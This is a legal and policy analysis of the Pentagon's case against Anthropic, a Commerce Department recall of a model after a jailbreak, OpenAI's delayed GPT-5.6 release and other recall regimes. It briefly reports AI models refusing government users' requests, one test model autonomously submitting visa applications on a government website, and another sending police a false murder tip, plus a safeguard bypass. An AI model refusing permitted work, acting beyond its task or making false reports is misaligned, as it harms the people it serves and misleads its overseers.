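To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

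Much of the evidence of motive came from officials themselves. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memorandum 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision.

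The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had been ready to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later worked with the company on its Mythos model.

During the case, government lawyers moved away from Michael's main technical argument, which was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that a model installed in Pentagon systems is static, and that the company cannot reach it, change it, shut it down or read what users ask it. The government did not rebut this. The Pentagon also tests every new version and decides when to install it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery. In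 a filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic called this a "retreat" and said it was enough to make the designation unlawful.

Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but she found no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. She read section 3252 as covering covert attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also faulted the procedure because Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work, the wrong official had written the risk assessment, and Anthropic had no chance to correct mistakes about its technology before the government acted.

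Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, thought she had given too little weight to the Pentagon's practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An army does need to know that its tools will work. Thayer's argument succeeded in the Washington case four weeks later.

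### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

The Washington panel had been cautious about intervening from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, the law firm Jones Walker noted.

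Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji* ruling on export controls, answered that question in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could reach into Pentagon systems, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Katsas gave three reasons why the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk:

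- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks.
- More than once, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Lin had considered similar incidents and found them unconvincing. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one military use, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

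The rulings differ partly because the judges applied different statutes. Lin asked whether an adversary might subvert a system, while Katsas asked whether any person might manipulate a product, which is a much easier test to meet. A supplier that openly trains its own limits into a model is not obviously a saboteur, but it could be said, at a stretch, to manipulate how the product works. Both judges could therefore be right about the statute they applied.

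Their disagreement about free speech is harder to explain. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had considered much the same explanation and rejected it. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and government lawyers had effectively conceded that signing the new terms would not have removed the risk they feared. But she was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which gave her more evidence of punishment than the exclusion alone would have.

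The courts also differed on procedure. Katsas held that prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse excluding Anthropic before it could respond. She relied on *Hesai*, an August 2026 ruling by the D.C. Circuit itself. That ruling required officials to disclose their unclassified evidence before labelling a firm a Chinese military company, unless they could show a particular need for speed.

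Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington over the definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic met that definition, but that was the majority's position, so the summary presumably left out a "not".

### Neither judgment is final

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, either by the panel or by all the court's active judges (*en banc*). Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that he skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

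Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts refuse most petitions for rehearing by the full court. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the court does not appear to have decided it by early December. Until it does, the panel's ruling binds trial courts in Washington.

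Lin's ruling is also open to appeal. The government had already appealed her temporary March order to the federal appeals court in San Francisco, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

### How the September ruling could help defend a recall

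A government lawyer defending another order like the June directive would cite the D.C. Circuit first for how little evidence it required. The court accepted a few refusals and one unresolved argument as enough to establish a risk, without requiring the Pentagon to show that Anthropic had interfered with a military operation or wanted to. By that standard, a report from Amazon's researchers that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards looks like respectable evidence, even if experts disagree about how serious the bypass was.

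The government also won under fairly demanding review. The 2018 Act lets the court set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record. A company challenging an export-control letter can bring only the much narrower *ultra vires* claim, so judges who deferred to the Pentagon would probably defer at least as much to BIS.

Katsas's reasoning about training could also matter beyond procurement. In March the government complained that Anthropic's restrictions were too tight, and in June that they were too loose. Both complaints rest on the idea that a developer's private choices about a model's behaviour can create a public security risk, and a federal appeals court has now accepted a version of that idea. The trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain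 risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, but its warning seems fair given the majority's reasoning.

Anthropic has far more control over its commercial models than over the copies in Pentagon systems, because the commercial models run on servers it can reach at any time. That control would strengthen the case of a buyer who feared interference. It does less to support a government's case for a recall, because Anthropic can also use it to repair a weak safeguard or block an attacker without withdrawing the product.

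### Why a procurement case may say little about commercial sales

The opposing reading rests on a difference between the two government actions. In September the court allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. A government, like any customer, has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could drop Anthropic whenever it liked. In June, however, Lutnick restricted sales to other people.

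When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts balance its need to run its operations against the other party's right to speak, under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). They don't make that allowance when it regulates the public. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond contracting because they cut the company off from private firms and made an example of it. A recall of a commercial model is much more clearly regulation.

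The government's retreat in court supports this reading. Hegseth had announced that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers did not defend this ban and conceded that no statute authorised it. They also said the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude in commercial work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

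The statutes also differ. Section 4713 expressly allows an agency to exclude a supplier, so the judges mainly had to decide whether Anthropic met the definition. In a recall case, judges would first have to decide whether Congress gave BIS any power over remote use, and they could not settle that by deferring to officials about a model's danger. The narrower reading is therefore more convincing on legal authority, while the broader one is more convincing on whether a court would believe the government's account of the risk.

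### How far retaliation would limit a recall

Lin's judgment would help a developer challenging a recall less than its result suggests. She ruled for Anthropic on its free-speech and due-process claims and on most of its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but the APA claims would not be available against an export-control order. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had acted *ultra vires*, because alleging that a president exceeded a statute is not enough to show that he breached the Constitution. A developer in a recall case would therefore have to rely mainly on free-speech and due-process claims.

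On due process, Lin's reasoning fits the events of June quite well. She thought advance notice mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about how its models work. If the company had seen the evidence before the June directive, it might likewise have shown that other models could find the same software flaws. The government would have a better claim to urgency than Hegseth had, though, since Fable 5 was already in public use and officials believed attackers could exploit it.

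The retaliation claim would be weaker. Amazon's report came before Lutnick's letter, whereas Michael wrote his justification after Hegseth had announced the punishment. Lutnick gave no sign in his published reasons that he objected to Anthropic's opinions, and the administration held back an OpenAI model in the same month. Although Hegseth celebrated the directive, he did not issue it.

Lin could see the motive in the Pentagon case because the president and the defence secretary had posted it on social media. If an official with the same motive instead sent a short private letter about diversion risks, a court would have much less evidence of that motive.

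## Has the government kept controlling model releases since the recall?

Thirteen days after the June directive, journalists reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed. Officials have since adopted a confidential review process for the most capable models and told all AI companies to report incidents involving their models. Critics call this de facto licensing, while the administration says companies decide when to release a model. Both sides cite an executive order that President Trump signed ten days before the recall.

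### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its first Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Officials fought for weeks over how strict and how mandatory government testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump signed the final version on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up this process:

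1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures the hacking abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

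The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Trump set no limit on how long they may have it before the public does, so a developer that follows the process could wait much longer than a month to sell its product widely.

Trump also added a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A White House official later cited the order as a bar on any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer only limits what officials can do under this part of the order. Another clause expressly preserves agencies' statutory authority, including whatever power ECRA gives BIS over AI models.

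The disclaimer would therefore have helped Anthropic little in June. It refers to "new" models, and Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have sued Lutnick for ignoring it. The June directive probably did not breach the order, though a licence requirement imposed ten days later was hard to reconcile with what Trump had just told the industry.

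The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing, and warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect the industry's compliance. OpenAI had already complied by the time the report appeared on 9 July.

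### How OpenAI came to delay GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

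A source told Axios that the administration stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because the administration had suddenly become stricter. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) supports the comparison, reporting that the strongest version was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model fell below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its safety policy, but chose a phased release partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model.

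On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that customers had to be "cleared". McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reported that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

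On the same day, Lutnick sent Anthropic his list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. For a short time, two leading American developers could offer their newest models only to customers the government had approved. An export-control order imposed this limit on Anthropic, while OpenAI had agreed to it on request.

OpenAI objected to the arrangement, writing that the process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It described the delay as a short-term step while it worked with officials on the framework Trump had ordered. On social media, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day.

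CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI had a "green light" for a broad launch. That is about a week later than the date Leicht and Phillips-Robins gave for the end of the restriction. The White House rejected the description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

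OpenAI seems to have seen it differently. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that the company said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent, but did not say what they were. He supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

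Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched it openly on 26 June, the request delayed the launch by 13 days. On 8 July, during that delay, Elon Musk said that his competing company was making its leading model, Grok 4.5, available to the public, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

### The unpublished framework

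The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, around the deadline in the order, and decided not to publish it. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco said the White House had chosen to share it confidentially with a few AI companies, and objected that the public would not know how the government evaluated models or what standards it expected companies to meet. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also reported that many details remained confidential.

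Officials have reasonable grounds for keeping the hacking tests secret. If they published the tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worried the United States most. But Trump's order called for a classified benchmark without requiring officials to hide the rest of the review process, such as how long a review takes, who conducts it and what happens if a company disagrees with the result. Publishing those details would reveal little about how to attack a computer system.

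Several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework, and a public-records lawsuit followed in September. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified material and confidential business information, so a plaintiff who wins may still receive a heavily redacted document. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a developer that takes part can still share its model with foreign governments.

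Secrecy also makes it hard to measure how far the practice has spread. When a company launches a model after August, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model fell below the threshold, passed a review quickly or waited weeks for one. OpenAI's delay became public after journalists reported on a memo from Altman to his staff, and the company confirmed it the next day. Another company might keep such a request quiet and choose a later launch date.

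### What the task force ordered in October

On 29 September Trump and leading AI executives signed an accord at the White House. The signatories included Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Musk, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open making these steps law later.

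A few days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic in the supply-chain dispute.

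The task force took its first action on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its models. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August. A State Department official said that staff had processed none of them and that no system had been hacked. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the task force's full response.

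Its leaders told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public at once and to repair any harm. They then told all "SI companies" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, remedy the damage, cooperate with law enforcement and add safeguards to prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", they wrote, calling it "a critical national security obligation".

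Their statement cites no statute that creates this obligation. It refers to the government's duty to protect its systems and the public, and to the accord, which it calls a memorandum of understanding. That duty is a reason to have a rule, but it does not give officials the power to make one. The accord is also a weak source of legal obligations, because it was voluntary, Trump described it as only morally binding, and companies that never signed it have not promised anything. The task force did not define an "SI company" or an "incident", and Curi and colleagues noted that it left penalties and enforcement unclear.

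Individual members of the group have powers through their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises as deception. If a company signed the accord and then hid a serious incident, Ferguson might have grounds to investigate. But he would be using the commission's powers under its own statute, subject to the usual procedures and court review.

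Anthropic is in a weaker position than its competitors. To get Fable 5 back, it had promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and Lutnick had kept the right to restore the export controls if circumstances changed. A test model that fills in visa forms by itself is not quite a jailbreak or misuse. Still, if Anthropic had refused to cooperate in October, officials could have cited their earlier written warning that they might restore the controls.

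The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends about 12 February 2027. Members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biological dangers and control of the models. The White House said they did not discuss new laws or rules.

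Michael will build the system companies use to report incidents, which is meant to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In June, officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from a phone call. With the system, they would hear of more jailbreaks, and sooner. Technical staff would have time to judge how serious each one is, which could lead to calmer decisions, but officials would also have many more occasions to consider a recall.

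Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the October instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The administration was seeking information and repairs, however, and the task force did not tell any company to withdraw or delay a model.

### One order, one request and one instruction

The table sets out how the government has acted on models and their developers since June, including the recall itself.

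| Model or company | Date in 2026 | Instrument | Legal basis cited | Compelled or agreed? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Commerce Department order | ECRA and the EAR | Compelled | Off the market for 18 to 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June, eased 26 June | Same order, later lifted for listed organisations | ECRA and the EAR | Compelled | 14 days for the listed organisations, longer for others |
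| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | White House request, then government testing | No statute; the White House cited Executive Order 14409 to show that testing was voluntary | Agreed, reluctantly | 13 days before general release |
| Covered frontier models | From August | Confidential framework | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary on paper | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access, then no stated limit |
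| All AI companies | 9 October | Task force instruction to report and remedy incidents | No statute; the task force cited the September accord | "Not optional", but with no stated penalty | None |

The government has stayed closely involved in AI releases since the June recall, but only the recall rested on a claim of legal power to keep a model from customers. The administration has since used requests, voluntary testing and a general instruction, none of which took a model away from people already using it.

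### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government has kept controlling model releases. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration now acts like a licensing authority by setting the standards that new models must meet and deciding who may use them early and when the public may have them. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks that together they do. He says experts across the political spectrum have described the system in the same way.

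Conner's argument depends on the threat behind the White House's requests. OpenAI could refuse in theory, but it had just seen the government shut off a competitor's newest product, and in February it had watched the Pentagon turn on Anthropic for holding out over a contract. Seeing both episodes would affect how a company interprets a White House request. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work soon after the Pentagon dispute came to a head.

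Conner also worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and he gives no evidence that anything like them has happened. Secrecy would make such unequal treatment harder to challenge, whereas under published rules a rejected company could point to a competitor in the same position and ask why it was treated better. Conner does not object to every restriction. He accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

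The administration has a stronger argument than the flat denial it gave in July, because pre-release testing began before the recall. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. A source also told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. If so, OpenAI did not begin cooperating out of fear of the June directive. It had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could find flaws in widely used browsers, and government testers may know about threats that the company does not.

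The older agreements explain the testing better than the delay. A developer can let officials test a model and still choose its own launch date. But in June, OpenAI gave up a planned open launch and let the government vet its customers, and said publicly that it would have preferred not to. The older agreements, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, gave officials no say over a model's launch or a developer's customers.

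Conner's account of the GPT-5.6 release is more convincing than the White House official's. Although the official was right that no law required OpenAI to get permission, the company waited for a signal and launched two days after receiving it, roughly as it would have if it needed a licence. Conner's case that a whole licensing system exists is less secure, because it relies heavily on one delayed release, and the recall he also counts came after Fable 5 had gone on sale without any licence. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules as a "shadow AI policy". That label may still be more accurate, because applicants for a licence normally know what they have to do to get one.

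### Why companies comply

OpenAI's decision to delay the release makes sense even if its lawyers thought that a second export-control order would be unlawful. OpenAI also has users all over the world and sells remote access to its models, so a letter like Lutnick's could have disrupted it similarly. Losing about two weeks on a product that nobody was using yet was less harmful than risking a sudden shutdown soon after launch, followed by a lawsuit under rules that favour the government.

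For that reason, OpenAI's compliance is poor evidence that the government has legal power over releases. It shows that the company thought officials might act and that resisting them would hurt it. OpenAI also had its own security concerns and wanted good relations with a large customer, so its compliance doesn't prove that it acted only out of fear. A clearer test would come if a developer with no government contracts declined a request and released its model on schedule. The government would then have to issue an order citing a statute or drop the matter.

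A request can also break the law when officials back it with a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices that certain titles were unsuitable for young readers and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Supreme Court looked at how the notices worked in practice, found that distributors had not complied voluntarily, and held the scheme unconstitutional. A developer could make a similar argument about a request to delay a model. It would need evidence that officials had threatened it, and the memory of what happened to Anthropic might not be enough. It would also have to persuade the court that releasing a model is speech, which is unsettled.

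The White House's insistence that everything is voluntary may make it harder for the government to defend a claim of legal power over releases later. Lawyers who want to show a long executive practice need examples in which officials openly used the power they claim. GPT-5.6 would be a poor example because an official said on the record that the government had neither required permission nor granted it. The framework would also be a poor example, because the order behind it disclaims any power to license models and Congress can hardly have accepted a process it has not been allowed to read.

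Informal requests still help officials in the short term, because each quiet delay makes the next one seem more normal to the people who plan product launches. Altman said that OpenAI now understood the process and would find it smoother next time, which suggests that the company had begun to adjust by July.

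## How do recall powers work in other industries and countries?

Congress has given American agencies the power to recall cars, consumer goods, medical devices and food, and some agencies can act before the company gets a hearing. The June directive differed from these powers mainly in how little Lutnick had to establish beforehand and in setting no deadline for reviewing his decision, rather than in its speed.

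### Cars and consumer products

The process for cars is the slowest. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the Secretary of Transportation starts with an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a safety standard. The Secretary must immediately send the manufacturer the information behind the decision and publish a notice. The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. The Secretary must hear those arguments before making a final decision and ordering the company to notify owners and fix the cars.

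A manufacturer that still disagrees can fight the order in a federal trial court. In the meantime, under *49 USC 30121*, the Secretary can make it send owners a provisional notice saying that it is contesting the decision. The government sometimes loses these cases. In 1983 it sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars whose brakes it said locked too easily. A trial judge rejected the claim in 1987, and the D.C. Circuit agreed a year later.

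For most other household goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop selling a product, repair it or refund buyers. The U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* requires a substantial risk of injury to the public and, normally, a formal hearing first. The commission can skip the hearing if it believes a product is "imminently hazardous", which the U.S. Code defines as posing an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. But it must first notify the manufacturer and file a case in federal court. If the judge finds that the product is not imminently hazardous, the commission must cancel its order.

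### Medical devices and food

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can move faster. If it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause death or serious harm to health, the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* requires it to order an immediate stop to distribution. The FDA must then offer the company a hearing within 10 days, and it must withdraw the order if the grounds are inadequate. It can require a recall only after offering the hearing.

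For food, the U.S. Code requires the FDA to first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distribution at once, but must offer a hearing within two days. Only the FDA's commissioner may order the recall. The agency must also report to Congress each year on how it used the power, including any case in which no test had confirmed the contamination.

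Congress has extended these powers one product at a time. The FDA still has no general power to order recalls of prescription drugs, although it can withdraw their approval. For opioids and other controlled substances, the U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* lets the agency stop distribution after offering to consult the company, again with a hearing within 10 days.

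Officials seldom need to order a recall. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, manufacturers carry out almost all recalls voluntarily. Congress gave the agency the power to order food recalls in January 2011, and the FDA first ordered a recall under it in April 2018, after a maker of herbal supplements refused to withdraw products contaminated with salmonella.

This history supports the government's case. By Sacks's account, officials asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and ordered controls only after he declined. The food statute prescribes much the same sequence. Most American recalls also happen through a private request backed by the possibility of an order, so the phone calls of 12 June were not improper in themselves.

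### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the broadest of these emergency powers. Its head can issue an order that takes effect immediately after finding "an emergency" related to safety in air commerce, and the statute does not specify how likely or serious the harm must be.

The agency used this power against the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) explained that wreckage from the second crash and better satellite tracking had that day suggested the two accidents might have a common cause. Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell did not claim to have proved one. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, and airlines could get permits to fly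 empty planes to storage or repair.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after dozens of other countries had done so, and had defended the aircraft's safety in the meantime, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020), issued on 18 November, allowed each existing American plane to fly again once it had received the repairs listed in a published safety directive.

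| Power | Who decides | Standard of danger | Evidence | Notice and hearing | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 49 U.S.C. 30118 | Secretary of Transportation | Safety defect or breach of a safety standard | Tests, inspections or other research, disclosed to the manufacturer | Hearing before the final decision | Until the company has remedied the defect | Federal trial court |
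| Consumer products, 15 U.S.C. 2064 | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Substantial risk of injury to the public | Findings after a formal hearing | Hearing first, unless the product is imminently hazardous and the commission has gone to court | No fixed limit; temporary court injunctions last up to 30 days and can be extended | Federal court |
| Medical devices, 21 U.S.C. 360h(e) | FDA | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health | A finding of that probability | **Can act before a hearing**, which must follow within 10 days | Until the recall is complete or the FDA withdraws the order | Federal court |
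| Food, 21 U.S.C. 350l | FDA commissioner | Reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or mislabelled, and that it will cause death or serious harm | Company reports or other information | Chance to recall voluntarily; the FDA **can then act before a hearing**, which must follow within two days | Until the recall is complete or the FDA withdraws the order | Federal court |
| 737 MAX grounding, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | Head of the FAA | Emergency related to safety in air commerce | Two crashes, wreckage and flight-path data, set out in the order | **Acted before any hearing** | Until rescinded; 20 months | Federal appeals court, within 60 days |
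| June directive, ECRA and EAR | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, or emerging technology essential to national security | No facts given in the letter | **Acted before any hearing**, and set no date for one | Until withdrawn; 18 days | No ordinary review, only constitutional and *ultra vires* claims |

### What a two-day hearing could have changed

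If the food procedure had bound Lutnick, Anthropic would have had a hearing by Sunday 14 June, or by 22 June under the device procedure. Either procedure would have forced the government to show Anthropic its evidence while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models to an official required to withdraw the order if the grounds were inadequate. The two sides did begin talking that weekend, but Lutnick had no deadline and no duty to reach a decision.

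The government could object that national security differs from food safety because officials may rely on intelligence they cannot show to a company. That is a good reason to hold a hearing in private or to withhold some of the evidence. It is a weaker reason to hold no hearing in this case, because the jailbreak report came from Amazon, which had already told Anthropic about it.

The older powers also make some allowance for people who depend on the product. The FDA cannot recall a device from a hospital if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. It can limit a stop on food sales to certain areas if doing so would not endanger the public. The June directive made no such allowance, although cutting off the defenders in Project Glasswing also carried a security risk, which Lutnick dealt with only two weeks later.

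### Is a jailbreak a defect?

Most recall laws were written for products that hurt people in ordinary use. The danger from Fable 5, if there was any, was that someone might deliberately misuse it against a third party. Car regulators have dealt with two fairly similar cases, which support different conclusions.

In July 2015 two security researchers showed they could take control of a moving Jeep over the internet. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw with a software update, though there were no known real attacks. This supports the view that a regulator can act on a demonstrated weakness before anyone is harmed.

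In 2023 a group of state attorneys general asked for a recall of Kia and Hyundai cars that thieves had learned to start without a key. Some of the thefts had ended in fatal crashes. Federal regulators declined, partly because the danger came from criminals who broke into the cars and forced the ignition.

A jailbreak resembles the thefts because a wrongdoer has to defeat a protective feature. It also resembles the Jeep because the maker can repair the weakness centrally and the potential harm extends well beyond one stolen car. Under the car statute, the government would have had a credible argument that a failed safeguard is a defect. It would also have had to show that this particular failure affected safety, and Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been important evidence on that question.

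### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union does have a law written for withdrawing AI models. European Commission's *Article 93*, part of the EU's AI Act, lets the Commission, the EU's executive, request three kinds of measure from the developer of a general-purpose model:

- steps to comply with the developer's legal obligations
- measures to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
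- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The standard for a recall is loose. The measure need only be "necessary and appropriate", and the requirement of a "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the clause on risk reduction. A court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting such a severe measure, but the article doesn't set a threshold as clear as the FDA's.

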